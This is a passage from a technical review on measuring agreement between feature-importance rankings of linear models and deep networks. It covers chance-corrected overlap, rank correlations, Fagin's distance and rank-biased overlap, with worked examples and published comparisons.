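The number d should count only features that could have appeared in the lists. For a global ranking, that usually means every input feature. For the explanation of a single text, it means the distinct words in that text. Using the whole vocabulary would make the chance level look close to zero.

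The burrito review that Lai and colleagues used as an example has about 55 distinct words. Two random top-10 lists from it would share 1.8 words on average, and four or more about 7% of the time. The SVM's coefficients and LIME on the LSTM shared four words, which is therefore weak evidence of agreement beyond chance. LIME's lists for the two models shared six words, and random lists would share six or more only about 0.1% of the time.

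#### Lists of different lengths, and more than two lists

An L1 penalty can leave the linear model with a shorter list than the network. Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, examined 15 published measures. They found that Jaccard similarity lacks a correction for chance and that Kuncheva's index can't handle lists of different lengths. Their own measure does both, and for lists of equal length it is the same as Kuncheva's index. For two lists it simplifies to

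1 − [ u / (2d) ] / [ (m/d)(1 − m/d) ]

where u is the number of features that appear in only one list and m is the average length of the lists. Suppose the penalty had set the coefficients of G, H, I and J to zero. The linear model's list would then contain only A to F, all of which are in the network's top ten. Four features (K, L, M and N) appear in only one list and the average length is eight, so the index is 1 − 0.10/0.24, or 0.58. It falls short of 1 because the network's list has extra features.

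Chance matches also become common when researchers compare many lists and pick out the features that recur. *Statistical tests for the intersection of independent lists of genes* (2012) gives an example of six studies that each select their top 200 genes out of 10,000. If all six lists were random, the probability that at least 50 genes appeared in two or more of them would still be 84%. The probability that at least five genes appeared in three or more lists would be 2%, and the probability that any gene appeared in five would be 0.02%. A feature that ranks highly in two out of six models may therefore do so by chance.

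### When long lists have to agree

Sánchez-Hernández, Salido-Ruiz and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of Feature Selection Methods for Classification of Epileptic Seizure EEG Signals*, found very high similarity between long lists. They trained classifiers to detect seizures in electroencephalograms (EEGs), recordings of the brain's electrical activity. The EEGs came from two databases, one of 23 children and the other of 14 adults. For each classifier, they ranked the features by six methods, including the coefficients of a linear SVM, LIME and SHAP. They then kept the top 450, 150, 100 or 50 features from each ranking and measured the Jaccard similarity between every pair of methods.

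With 450 features and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels each case by its most similar training examples, similarities exceeded 0.85 in both databases. With 150 features, the most similar pair of methods reached only 0.43 for the adults and 0.19 for the children. Most pairs also had low similarity at 100 and 50 features.

The high figures at 450 features mostly result from the length of the lists. After removing near-duplicate features, Sánchez-Hernández and colleagues had 463 left for the adults and 536 for the children. Any two lists of 450 features out of 463 must share at least 437, so their Jaccard similarity would be at least 0.94 even if one ranking were the exact reverse of the other. The researchers expected a high overlap at this length and left it out of their discussion.

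The children's data are less clear-cut. Random lists of 450 features out of 536 would have a Jaccard similarity of about 0.72, so a value above 0.85 indicates some agreement. Each method dropped 86 features, and a similarity above 0.85 means that two methods dropped at least 50 of the same ones, compared with 14 expected by chance. The corrected index is at least 0.49, whether one compares the features kept or the features dropped. The methods agreed fairly well about which features were useless, but this doesn't show that they agreed about which were most important.

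At 150 features, that agreement had almost vanished. A Jaccard similarity of 0.19 corresponds to 47 or 48 shared features, compared with 42 expected by chance, and gives a chance-corrected index of about 0.05. This was the highest similarity among the 15 pairs of methods, and one method in the pair merges the rankings of the other five, so some overlap is unsurprising. The similarity of 0.43 for adults is more convincing, with 91 shared features compared with 49 expected by chance and a corrected index of 0.42.

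Similarity didn't fall for every pair of methods as the list got shorter. When LIME and SHAP explained a neural network trained on the children's data, their similarity was 0.72 at 150 features, 0.71 at 100 and 1.0 at 50. On the adults' data, it was 0.52, 0.50 and 0.33 at the same lengths. After correction for chance, the drop from 0.52 to 0.50 becomes a rise from 0.53 to 0.57.

### Choosing k

The best choice of k depends on what people will do with the ranking. If an explanation shows users ten features, k = 10 is the obvious choice. If the aim is to find all the features that matter, k should be close to the number that plausibly matter. Irizarry and colleagues stopped at 100 because they didn't expect more than 100 genes to differ between their samples.

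*Assessment of statistical methods from single cell, bulk RNA-seq, and metagenomics* notes that overlap is highly variable for short lists and uninformative for lists that approach the total number of features. Replacing one feature changes the overlap by 0.2 at k = 5 but only by 0.01 at k = 100. The study used a maximum k of 100 for data on about 1,000 types of microbe.

Prediction accuracy can also help decide which list lengths to compare. Sánchez-Hernández and colleagues retrained their classifiers on shorter and shorter lists and didn't compare lists of fewer than 50 features, because several classifiers performed poorly below that length.

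A fixed k can cover very different shares of the features in different datasets. Krishna and colleagues used k = 5 for a dataset with only seven features, about defendants' risk of reoffending. Any two lists of five must then share at least three features, so the only possible overlaps are 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, and random lists average 0.71. The feature agreement they reported on this dataset tended to be slightly higher than their stricter measures, but with this k it could not fall below 0.6. For some comparisons between datasets, they instead used the top 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of features, which makes the overlap expected by chance the same across datasets.

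Reporting overlap at a single k can mislead, even when that k is sensible. A researcher could use the two lists in the worked example to report no agreement at k = 1, strong agreement at k = 5 or a result close to chance at k = 10. Lombardi and colleagues found that their linear model and deep network shared around 70% of their top 10 features, but a smaller percentage of their top 20 and 30. They had 389 features, so the overlap expected by chance was below 8% even at k = 30 and can't account for much of the difference. The two rankings mostly shared a small core of features and diverged after it.

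The choice of k can also change which of two comparisons shows more overlap. Irizarry and colleagues compared the two gene lists that each laboratory produced by measuring the same samples twice. One laboratory's lists shared 72% of their genes at k = 25, 68% at k = 50 and 50% at k = 100. Another's shared 44%, 72% and 81% at the same values of k. The first laboratory therefore looks far more consistent than the second at k = 25, but far less consistent at k = 100.

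The choice of list length sometimes has little effect on the measured overlap. *Intercenter reliability and validity of the rhesus macaque GeneChip* compares gene lists from three centres and reports overlaps of 0.73, 0.71, 0.68, 0.69 and 0.71 at 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 genes. Any one of these figures would have been a fair summary, but readers need to see the overlap at several lengths to know that.

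Averaging over k avoids picking a single list length. *An experimental study of the intrinsic stability of random forest variable importance* averages Kuncheva's index over list lengths up to a maximum of 100. In the worked example, the average for k = 1 to 10 is 0.45. This is a reasonable summary, but it hides the peak at k = 5 and the decline after it. Features near the top also count more in the average because they appear in more of the lists.

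Whatever the choice, researchers should make it before they see the curve. Otherwise it is tempting to report the peak.

### Error bands for a curve

The points on an overlap curve depend on each other. The lists still share at k = 6 every feature they shared at k = 5, so one chance match near the top raises the rest of the curve. A curve that stays above the chance line for 20 consecutive values of k is therefore much weaker evidence than 20 independent results.

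A band around the chance line shows whether the agreement could be luck. The hypergeometric distribution gives a 95% range for each k separately, but a random curve will leave this band somewhere more than 5% of the time because it has a chance to do so at every k. The worked example has the same problem, since the probability of 0.005 at k = 5 was the smallest of ten. A fairer test measures how often random lists would produce a probability that small at any k from 1 to 10. Adding up the chances of such a result at each k gives an upper limit of 0.011, so the agreement at k = 5 would still be unusual for random lists. This upper limit is valid even though the overlaps at different k are dependent, but it becomes too conservative when there are hundreds of list lengths.

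A better solution is a simultaneous band, which contains the whole of a random curve 95% of the time. *Graphical Test for Discrete Uniformity and its Applications in Goodness of Fit* (2021) constructs bands of this kind to test whether several samples come from the same distribution. Its counts also follow a hypergeometric distribution, so the idea carries over to overlap curves:

1. Shuffle one of the rankings several thousand times and compute the overlap curve each time.
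2. At each k, find the range that contains the middle 99% of the shuffled curves.
3. Count how many of the curves stay inside these ranges at every k.
4. Widen or narrow all the ranges together until 95% of the curves stay inside throughout.

Overlap can only take certain values, so the final figure may not be exactly 95%. In the paper's experiments, the bands came very close to their target.

Two rankings can easily agree more than shuffled lists do, however. Ekstrøm, Gerds and colleagues (2015), in *Sequential rank agreement methods for comparison of ranked lists*, call the comparison with shuffled lists quite unrealistic because it assumes that the two methods are completely independent. They propose shuffling the outcomes in the dataset instead, which breaks their relationship with the features, and then running both methods again. They tried both approaches on four rankings of 3,051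 genes from 38 tumour samples, using 400 shuffles for each and a measure based on differences in rank. The rankings agreed more closely when the outcomes were shuffled than when the lists were, because the four methods tended to pick similar genes even when the associations were spurious.

The same could easily happen with a linear model and a deep network. If both tend to give more weight to common words, for example, their lists will overlap by more than k/d even when neither has learned any real relationship between the words and the outcomes. Shuffling the outcomes would reveal this, but it requires retraining the network hundreds of times.

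A band around the observed curve shows how much the overlap would change with different data. Researchers usually estimate this with the bootstrap, which creates new datasets of the same size by drawing cases at random, with replacement, from the original. They can retrain both models on each new dataset, recompute both rankings and plot the spread of the resulting curves. Nogueira and colleagues use bootstrap samples to derive confidence intervals for their own index, but that index measures how consistently one procedure selects features, not how well two different models agree.

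Error bars in published comparisons often cover only a small part of the variation in overlap. The standard errors that Krishna and colleagues report for the seven-feature dataset are at most 0.009, but they reflect variation between test cases for a single trained network. A retrained network might give quite different overlaps.

Repeated measurements also show how high a curve could realistically go. In the microarray study by Irizarry and colleagues, two sets of measurements from one laboratory shared 65% of their top 100 genes. That laboratory's overlap with four others that used the same type of microarray was between 52% and 60%, which is well short of 100% but only slightly below the overlap between its own two sets.

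## When should order and sign count as well?

Overlap at k is perfect whenever two lists contain the same features, even if the order is reversed or the features push the prediction in opposite directions. Many people who use explanations would call that disagreement. In the interviews by Krishna and colleagues, 18 of the 25 data scientists said they looked carefully at the order of the top features, and 19 at whether each feature counted for or against the predicted class. Sixteen checked the relative order of particular features, such as whether salary mattered more than credit score in a loan decision. All but one of the 25 said importance values can't be compared directly across methods, so the stricter measures use ranks and signs.

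### Matching positions and signs

Krishna and colleagues define three stricter versions of overlap at k. Each one counts features and divides by k:

- Rank agreement counts features that have the same position in both top-k lists.
- Sign agreement counts features that are in both lists and have the same sign.
- Signed rank agreement counts features with the same position and the same sign.

In the earlier example with 20 features, the linear model's top five were A, B, C, D, E and the network's were C, A, K, B, E. They share four features, so the overlap is 0.80. Only E has the same position in both, so rank agreement is 0.20. Suppose the models give B opposite signs and agree on the signs of A, C and E. Sign agreement is then 0.60 and signed rank agreement is 0.20.

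Rank agreement can be low for very similar lists. The lists A B C D E and K A B C D share four features in the same order, but their rank agreement is zero because K pushes every other feature down one place. Rank agreement is also hard to distinguish from chance. A random list would match at least one of the linear model's five positions about 23% of the time, but would share four or more of the five features only 0.5% of the time. Rank agreement makes most sense when exact position matters, for example when a lender must tell applicants the main reason for a refusal.

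The other two measures that Krishna and colleagues define apply to a chosen set of features instead of a top-k list. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order. Rank correlation is Spearman's correlation between the two rankings. Suppose the linear model ranks four features in the order A, B, C, E and the network ranks them C, A, B, E. Four of the six pairs are in the same order, so pairwise rank agreement is 0.67. Random orders average 0.5 however many features there are, so 0.67 is not much above chance.

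Rank agreement depends on which features are compared. Comparing only shared features leaves out D and K, which the two lists disagree about most. If two lists share only two features, their pairwise rank agreement is either 0 or 1.

### When can signs be compared?

A feature's sign only has meaning relative to some output. Krishna and colleagues define it relative to the predicted class, which works when several methods explain the same prediction by the same model. But two different models may predict different classes. Suppose a recent bankruptcy pushes both a linear model and a network towards refusing a loan, but the linear model predicts refusal and the network predicts approval. If signs are relative to each model's own prediction, bankruptcy gets a positive sign for the linear model and a negative sign for the network, even though it pushes both towards refusal.

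The solution is to explain the same class, such as refusal, for both models. With two classes and explanations on the log-odds scale, reversing all the signs turns an explanation of one class into an explanation of the other. With three or more classes, both explanations have to be computed for the same class. Even that may not be enough for a logistic regression with a separate set of coefficients for each class, because adding the same number to a feature's coefficients for every class can change their signs without changing any predictions. The difference between a feature's coefficients for two named classes stays the same, and a network's explanation can target the difference between its scores for those two classes.

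A feature's coefficient and its contribution can also have different signs within a single model. If higher income makes refusal less likely, income has a negative coefficient, but for an applicant with below-average income, the SHAP value w(x − mean of x) is positive because the low income makes refusal more likely. A network's local SHAP values should therefore be compared with the linear model's contributions for the same case. The distinction matters less for words that occur in a text, because their coefficients and SHAP values always have the same sign in a linear model with independent inputs.

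Global rankings by mean absolute SHAP value have no signs. One way to recover a direction is to check whether a feature's SHAP values tend to rise or fall as the feature increases. This may fail for a network. For example, if the network predicts high risk for both very young and very old patients, no single sign describes the effect of age.

### Correlation over all features

Spearman's and Kendall's correlations compare complete rankings. Both equal 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones, and average 0 for random ones. Without ties, Spearman's correlation is

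ρ = 1 − 6 Σδ² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of features and δ is the difference between a feature's two ranks. Kendall's correlation counts pairs:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / (n(n − 1)/2)

For the four shared features in the example, ρ is 0.40 and τ is (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33. Without ties, τ is twice the pairwise rank agreement minus 1.

Neither Kendall's τ nor Spearman's ρ gives extra weight to the top of the ranking, which contains few of the features. With 100 features, only 45 of the 4,950 pairs lie entirely within the top ten. Suppose two models rank the same ten features highest, in the same order, and rank the other 90 at random because those features hardly affect the output. On average, τ would be only 0.19 and ρ 0.27.

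Rank correlation can also be high when two rankings have completely different top features. If two rankings of 100 features are identical except that one swaps the first ten features with the next ten, their top-10 lists have nothing in common, but Kendall's τ is 0.96 and Spearman's ρ is 0.99.

*A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties* (Vigna, 2014) shows both problems in rankings of about four million Wikipedia pages. Ranking the pages by number of incoming links and by PageRank, an early Google measure of a page's importance, gives top-20 lists that share 18 pages, but τ is only 0.75 over all pages and 0.31 among pages with one or two incoming links. Two other measures, closeness and harmonic centrality, share none of their top 20 pages, yet their τ of 0.92 is the highest of any pair. They rank 89% of the pages almost identically, which outweighs the differences at the top.

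Spearman's correlation also squares differences in rank, so a feature that moves 50 places counts 100 times as much as one that moves five. *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior* (2026) gives this as a reason not to compare rankings of training documents with it, because the bottom ranks would dominate.

Vigna proposes a weighted version of τ that handles ties and gives each pair its own weight, so that reversing two important features can lower the score more than reversing two unimportant ones. The researcher has to choose the weights, and different weights can give different results. The ordinary correlations remain the right choice when every feature matters equally, for example when a researcher wants to know whether two models agree on which inputs are safe to stop collecting as well as which are most important.

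### A distance for top-k lists

A correlation requires both rankings to contain the same features, but two top-k lists rarely do. *Comparing Top k Lists* (Fagin, Kumar and Sivakumar, 2003) extended Kendall's approach to such lists, mainly to compare search engine results.

Their distance considers every pair of features that appear in at least one of the lists. It relies on the fact that any feature in a top-k list must rank ahead of any feature outside it. There are four kinds of pair:

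1. Both features are in both lists. The penalty is 0 if the order is the same and 1 if it is reversed.
2. Both are in one list, but only one of them is in the other. The one in both lists must be ahead in the second ranking. The penalty is 0 if it is also ahead in the first and 1 if it isn't.
3. Each feature is in a different list. The two rankings must put them in opposite orders, so the penalty is 1.
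4. Both are in one list and neither is in the other. Their order in the second ranking is unknown, so the penalty is a number p that the researcher chooses. Setting p = 0 is optimistic, since it assumes that the orders match, and p = ½ is neutral.

The top fives in the example contain six distinct features, which form 15 pairs.

| Kind of pair | Number of pairs | Pairs with a penalty | Total penalty |
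|---|---|---|---|
| Both features in both lists | 6 | A and C, B and C | 2 |
| Both in one list, one in the other | 8 | D and E, K and B, K and E | 3 |
| Each in a different list | 1 | D and K | 1 |
| Both in one list, neither in the other | 0 | none | 0 |

The distance is 6. Two top-five lists with no features in common would have a distance of 25 if p = 0 and 35 if p = ½, while two lists of the same five features in opposite orders would have a distance of 10. Dividing 6 by 25 gives 0.24, so the example is about a quarter of the way from identical lists to completely different ones.

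At k = 5 these lists have no pairs of the fourth kind, so p doesn't affect the distance between them. At k = 10 they have 12 such pairs, and the distance is 26 with p = 0 and 32 with p = ½. The maximum distance also rises, from 100 to 145, so dividing by it gives 0.26 with p = 0 and 0.22 with p = ½, and the lists look slightly more similar on this scale under the larger penalty.

A related measure adds up differences in rank instead of counting reversed pairs. *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (Levi-Yosefi, Agmon and colleagues, 2026) used it for explanations of networks that make predictions from databases. A feature outside the top k gets the average of the unlisted ranks, which is 13 for 20 features and k = 5. The score is 1 minus the ratio of the summed differences to the largest possible sum, which occurs when the two lists share no features.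 The example scores 1 − 24/100, or 0.76.

Like overlap at k, this score is inflated for long lists. When k covers all features, two rankings in opposite order still score about 0.5 and random ones average about 0.67, whereas random short lists score close to zero. Levi-Yosefi and colleagues compared lists covering between 5% and 100% of the columns in their larger databases. In regression tasks, where the network predicts a number, they found that agreement increased with k, but some of that increase would have occurred even with random rankings.

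### Rank-biased overlap

Fagin's distance still requires a choice of k. Rank-biased overlap, or RBO, takes a weighted average of the whole overlap curve, with more weight on short lists. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, designed it for lists that may be incomplete or share only some of their members, such as search results. If oₖ is the overlap at k, then

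RBO = (1 − q) × (o₁ + q o₂ + q² o₃ + …)

The parameter q, called the persistence, is between 0 and 1. If someone reads down both lists together and continues after each position with probability q, RBO is the overlap they can expect to have seen when they stop. On average they stop at position 1/(1 − q), so a persistence of 0.9 gives an average depth of 10. Features near the top count more because they are included in the overlap at every later depth.

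The formula continues indefinitely, but rankings are usually known only down to some depth n. The standard solution is to assume that the overlap stays at its last known value:

extrapolated RBO = (1 − q) × (o₁ + q o₂ + … + qⁿ⁻¹ oₙ) + qⁿ oₙ

For the example with q = 0.9 and n = 10, the weighted sum is 0.365. The last overlap is 0.60 and 0.9¹⁰ is 0.349, so the final term adds 0.209 and the extrapolated RBO is about 0.57. Webber and colleagues also define lower and upper limits, which are the lowest and highest values RBO could take depending on the unseen parts of the lists. For these lists the limits are 0.49 and 0.70.

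Leaving out the final term gives a much lower value on a different scale. Two identical lists would score only 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65, at a depth of 10. *GUDA* (2026), which estimates how groups of training images affect an image generator, uses this truncated version to compare rankings of 16 artistic styles and notes that the maximum is about 0.815. Without knowing the maximum, a reader could easily mistake a perfect match for a moderate one.

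The choice of persistence can matter more than the extrapolation. The table gives the extrapolated RBO of the example lists at a depth of 10, along with the average for random rankings of the same 20 features.

| Persistence | Average stopping depth | RBO of the two lists | Average for random rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.57 | 0.33 |

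With a persistence of 0.5, half the weight is on k = 1, where these lists share no features. A higher persistence puts more weight on k = 3 to 5, where they agree most. The last column shows that RBO, like plain overlap, has no correction for chance. This matters most when there are few features. With ten features, a persistence of 0.9 and a final overlap of 1, random rankings have an average RBO of 0.65, and even reversed rankings score 0.51.

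RBO's weights shrink rapidly down the list. Vigna considers this reasonable for short lists, or when only the first few items matter, but finds that it hides most of the differences between long rankings.

### Tied features

Ties, such as the zero coefficients that an L1 penalty produces, affect RBO too. Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, distinguish two meanings of a tie. It can mean that the items really are equal, or that they have some true order which the scores fail to reveal. They develop three versions of RBO:

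- RBOʷ treats tied items as equal and places them all at the top rank of their group.
- RBOᵃ treats the order as unknown and gives the average RBO over all the ways of breaking the ties.
- RBOᵇ also treats the order as unknown but corrects for the information lost, so that a ranking with ties still has a similarity of 1 to itself.

Suppose the linear model in the example gave A, B and C the same importance, while the network still ranked C first and A second. Listing the tied features alphabetically gives an RBO of 0.57, as before, while listing them as C A B gives 0.72. The tie-aware versions give 0.65 for RBOʷ, 0.62 for RBOᵃ and 0.66 for RBOᵇ.

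Breaking ties alphabetically or by any other fixed rule can inflate RBO, just as it inflates overlap at k, and Corsi and Urbano advise against it. Random tie-breaking is correct on average but adds noise, which RBOᵃ avoids. In 100,000 simulated pairs of rankings, with about half of the items tied on average, the treatment of ties changed RBO by more than 0.01 in roughly 70% of the comparisons. For real search results, which had fewer ties, it did so in about 12%.

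For features with zero coefficients, RBOʷ is the natural choice because the linear model treats them alike. But when SHAP values are approximate, two features with nearly equal values may swap places if the calculation is repeated, so their order is uncertain even though the values aren't exactly tied. Levi-Yosefi and colleagues handled this by treating scores as tied if they were below the highest score in the group by no more than 1% of the method's full range of scores. That threshold is a convention, and one based on how much the scores vary over repeated runs would be easier to justify.

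Kendall's correlation, τ, has similar variants. Corsi and Urbano describe τₐ as the average τ when ties are broken at random. It suits comparisons with a reference ranking, such as when a linear model's coefficients provide the right answer for testing an explanation method. The variant τ_b adjusts for ties in both rankings and suits comparisons where neither is the reference, such as when the aim is just to compare a linear model with a network.

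### RBO in recent comparisons of explanations

Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index*, used RBO to compare SHAP with importance scores derived from logic. They set the persistence to 0.5 and the depth to 5 because most people care about the top features. With these settings, the result depends heavily on the first feature, since two lists with different first features can't score above 0.5 even if the rest of their top five match. For one defendant in a dataset about reoffending, three methods picked the same four top features in different orders, so overlap at 4 would be 1.0 but RBO could be much lower.

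Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, used the same settings to compare SHAP with nuSHAP, a variant that scores features by whether fixing their values guarantees the prediction. They ranked the SHAP values both with and without their signs. On a dataset of DNA sequences, the mean RBO was 0.17 with one ranking and 0.43 with the other. On each of the other ten datasets, the two means differed by at most 0.06.

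Létoffé and colleagues conclude that the two tools are essentially uncorrelated. That fits the images of handwritten digits, where the mean RBO was 0.00, but not the iris flower data, where it was 0.84. The highest value for any single flower was 0.94, which is what the truncated formula gives for two identical rankings of four features. If they used that formula, a mean of 0.84 is close to the maximum.

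Changing the persistence in RBO doesn't always change the conclusion. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) compares four methods for estimating which parts of a prompt a language model relied on. It measures how closely each method's rankings from before further training match those from after. Raising the persistence from 0.5 to 0.8 changed the RBO values but left the comparison between methods largely the same.

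The choice between RBO and a measure based on importance values can matter much more. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) repeatedly explained the same predictions and compared the differences between explanations with a reference level from simulated random variation. On a credit dataset with ten features, almost no pairs of explanations exceeded that level when measured by the straight-line distance between their SHAP values. With RBO, 23% to 42% of pairs exceeded it for three of the models, including two neural networks. When several features have similar importance, tiny changes in their SHAP values can reorder them. Whether that is a serious disagreement depends on whether people will see the values or only the ranking.

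### Choosing a measure

| Question | Suitable measure | Result for the example |
|---|---|---|
| Do the top lists contain the same features? | Overlap at k | 0.80 at k = 5 |
| Does each feature have exactly the same position? | Rank agreement | 0.20 at k = 5 |
| Do the top features push the output in the same direction? | Sign agreement, with both models explaining the same class | 0.60 at k = 5, with the signs assumed above |
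| Do the models agree about the order of certain features? | Pairwise rank agreement or Kendall's τ | 0.67 or 0.33 for A, B, C and E |
| How different are two top-k lists in both members and order? | Fagin's distance | 6 out of 25 at k = 5, with p = 0 |
| Do the rankings agree near the top, without a fixed cutoff? | Extrapolated RBO | 0.57 with a persistence of 0.9 |
| Do the models agree about all features equally? | Spearman's ρ or Kendall's τ | Requires the order of all 20 features |

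τ and RBO are on different scales, so a τ of 0.33 doesn't indicate less agreement than an RBO of 0.57. Random rankings of the 20 features would have an average τ of 0 and an average RBO of 0.33. The safest approach is to compute the chance level for each measure by shuffling one of the rankings, and to report overlap at k alongside at least one measure that accounts for order.

Some studies already report several measures together. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) uses Spearman's ρ, Kendall's τ and RBO to compare methods that estimate which training examples influenced a language model. *MCIR* (2026) reports τ_b, ρ and the Jaccard similarity of the top four features for simulated data on household energy use. It compares its own importance scores with two versions of LOCO, which measures how much worse predictions become when a feature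 is left out. Jaccard similarity was 0.56 with the standard version and 0.67 with the version that weights different regions of the data, while τ_b was 0.44 and 0.45 respectively. The choice of LOCO version therefore noticeably changed agreement on the top four features but barely changed agreement on the overall order.

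## How much do linear models and deep networks agree in published comparisons?

Published figures range from near-perfect agreement to roughly chance level, and much of that variation comes from differences in study design. Most researchers apply one explanation method to both models, or use attention weights to rank a network's inputs. Few studies measure the overlap between a ranking based on a linear model's coefficients and a LIME, SHAP or integrated-gradients ranking for a deep network.

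### Six models of freight shipments

Balfaqih and Arief's freight study is one of the most thorough recent comparisons. Their data covered 5,964 shipments and 47 features: quantity, value, unit price and weight, plus yes/no columns for 38 destination countries and five product groups. They trained logistic regression, three neural networks and two ensembles of decision trees. For each model, they averaged the SHAP importances over 20 training runs, then compared the rankings for all 15 pairs of models.

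Over all 47 features, the Spearman correlations between rankings ranged from 0.83 to 0.98. For the top five features, the average Jaccard similarity was only 0.44, with pairs ranging from 0.11 to 1.00. A typical pair shared about three of its top five features (a similarity of 0.43), and two random lists would share three or more less than 1% of the time. The worst pair shared only one (0.11). Two random lists would share at least one 45% of the time, so this pair agreed no better than chance on the top five, even though its full rankings had a correlation of at least 0.83.

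Balfaqih and Arief attribute the high correlations to the many features that barely matter to any model. Coding each destination country as a separate feature probably contributed. Fourteen of the 38 countries have fewer than 20 shipments each, and averaging SHAP values over all shipments makes such rare features look unimportant. These countries are therefore likely to rank near the bottom for every model, whatever it has learned about them.

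Correlations can be much lower on other data. *On Pairwise Quantile Regression* (Therezien, Clémençon and colleagues, 2026) predicts unusually high or low similarity scores from a face-recognition system, using properties of the two photographs such as image quality and the person's age. It ranks the properties by mean absolute SHAP value. A neural network's rankings correlated with those of two kinds of boosted trees at only 0.18 to 0.36, while the two kinds of trees correlated with each other at 0.58 to 0.84. The properties include near-duplicates, such as two estimates of age and two indicators for glasses, and models can divide credit between these differently, which would lower the correlation. The study has no linear model, so it only shows how far a network can differ from another type of model.

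*Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues, 2026) also found low agreement when comparing 12 combinations of model and explanation method on each of four network-traffic datasets. The average top-5 overlap was between 0.17 and 0.32, and the average Spearman correlation between 0.26 and 0.31. These averages combine the effects of changing the model and changing the explanation method, and again none of the models was linear.

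#### Agreement after retraining

A model's feature ranking can also change when the model is retrained. Balfaqih and Arief trained each model 20 times on different random splits of the data and compared all 190 pairs of runs. Over all 47 features, logistic regression was the most stable, with an average correlation of 0.92, compared with 0.76 to 0.79 for the tree ensembles. For the top five features, the tree ensembles were the most stable, with average Jaccard similarities of 0.80 and 0.76, compared with 0.38 for the smallest network, which had only two hidden units.

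That retraining baseline of 0.38 is lower than the average agreement of 0.44 between different models. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the 0.44 comes from importances averaged over 20 runs, which removes much of the random variation. Training each model only once would probably give agreement below 0.44, and part of the disagreement would come from the training run and data split rather than the type of model.

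#### Logistic regression against the networks

The average of 0.44 covers all 15 pairs of models, only three of which match logistic regression with a neural network. Balfaqih and Arief give no separate average for those three, but their breakdown of importance shows that logistic regression resembled the two smaller networks, while the largest network resembled the tree ensembles. The lowest correlation over the full ranking was 0.83, between logistic regression and one of the tree ensembles, so logistic regression correlated with each network at more than 0.83.

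The largest network had only three hidden layers of 64 units, or about 11,500 parameters, so the results may not carry over to modern language or image models. The ranking for logistic regression also came from SHAP, not from its coefficients. With 43 yes/no columns of very different frequencies, ranking by standardised coefficients could have produced a different top five.

Models can agree more on a single case than they do globally. For one shipment of rapid test kits to Nigeria, all six models gave the destination the largest positive SHAP value. Balfaqih and Arief advise logistics teams to act on features that rank at the top in every model, and to treat a feature that ranks at the top in only one as a hypothesis to check.

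### Does the disagreement come from the models alone?

Balfaqih and Arief conclude that the disagreement reflects real differences between the models and not artefacts of the explanation procedure. Their evidence is a deletion test in which they replaced a model's five most important features with their average values and measured how much the predictions changed, then did the same with five random features.

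| How the five features were chosen | Mean change in predicted probability | Range across the six models | Predictions that switched class |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 18.3 points | 14.0 to 24.4 | 22.5% |
| LIME | 16.3 points | 9.2 to 23.7 | 17.8% |
| Random | 4.7 points | 3.5 to 7.2 | 5.2% |

The average values used in this test are impossible for yes/no columns. For example, a shipment can't go 12.5% to Nigeria. Balfaqih and Arief therefore repeated the test with values drawn at random from the training data. The changes were 19.3 points for SHAP, 17.9 for LIME and 5.9 for random removal. In all 20 runs, SHAP beat all 20 random orderings for every model.

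The test shows convincingly that the SHAP lists contain features the models use. It doesn't show that they contain the five most important ones, because random removal is easy to beat when most of the 47 features hardly matter. Suppose a model relied equally on ten features and ignored the other 37. Two lists could each name five of the ten without sharing any. Five random features would include only about one of the ten on average, so if the effects add up, deleting either list would change the predictions nearly five times as much as random removal. The observed ratio is about four, which is therefore compatible with very different lists for the same model.

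SHAP estimates can also be wrong in ways that a deletion test would miss. *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models* (2026) found that, on average, 47% of the inputs SHAP marked as relevant had zero-weight connections to the network's hidden layer, so they could not have affected its output. Removing the marked inputs could still easily beat random removal if the remaining ones mattered.

The check on the freight study's SHAP code doesn't rule out such errors, because it covered only logistic regression. When a model's score is a weighted sum, the regression inside Kernel SHAP can fit it perfectly, and a modest sample of feature sets is enough to recover the exact values. When a network has interactions between features, values estimated from such a sample may be inexact. Balfaqih and Arief sampled 400 of about 140 trillion possible feature sets for each prediction.

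Some of the disagreement is nevertheless likely to be real. All six models used the same data splits and explanation method, and averaging over 20 runs should have removed much of the sampling error. The models also fell into two groups that relied on recognisably different kinds of feature, which random error would be unlikely to produce. It is still unclear how much of the gap between 0.44 and 1 comes from real differences between the models. Deleting each model's top five features from the other models' inputs would help to clarify this. If deleting the largest network's top five affected logistic regression almost as much as deleting logistic regression's own, the two models would be more alike than their top fives suggest.

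### Three text classification tasks

Lai and colleagues made the broadest comparison on text in 2019. They used three tasks:

- deciding whether a Yelp review is positive or negative, with 12,000 reviews
- deciding whether a single sentence is positive or negative, using the SST benchmark
- deciding whether a hotel review is genuine or was written to deceive, with 1,200 reviews

The study trained linear SVMs with L1 and L2 penalties, the boosted-tree model XGBoost, an LSTM with attention, and BERT. For each model, it ranked the words in each text using a built-in method, LIME and SHAP. The built-in rankings used coefficients for the SVMs, reduction in training loss for XGBoost, and attention weights for the two deep networks. The study measured agreement as the average Jaccard similarity between lists of top words, with up to ten words per list, or up to five on SST. Random lists, averaged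 over 100 draws, gave the chance level.

The SVM and XGBoost rankings agreed more with each other than either did with a deep network's, whichever of the three methods produced them. The gap was usually large with built-in importance. On SST, XGBoost and the LSTM agreed less than random lists did when only the top one or two features were compared. The two SVMs, by contrast, had very similar top-10 lists on Yelp despite their different penalties.

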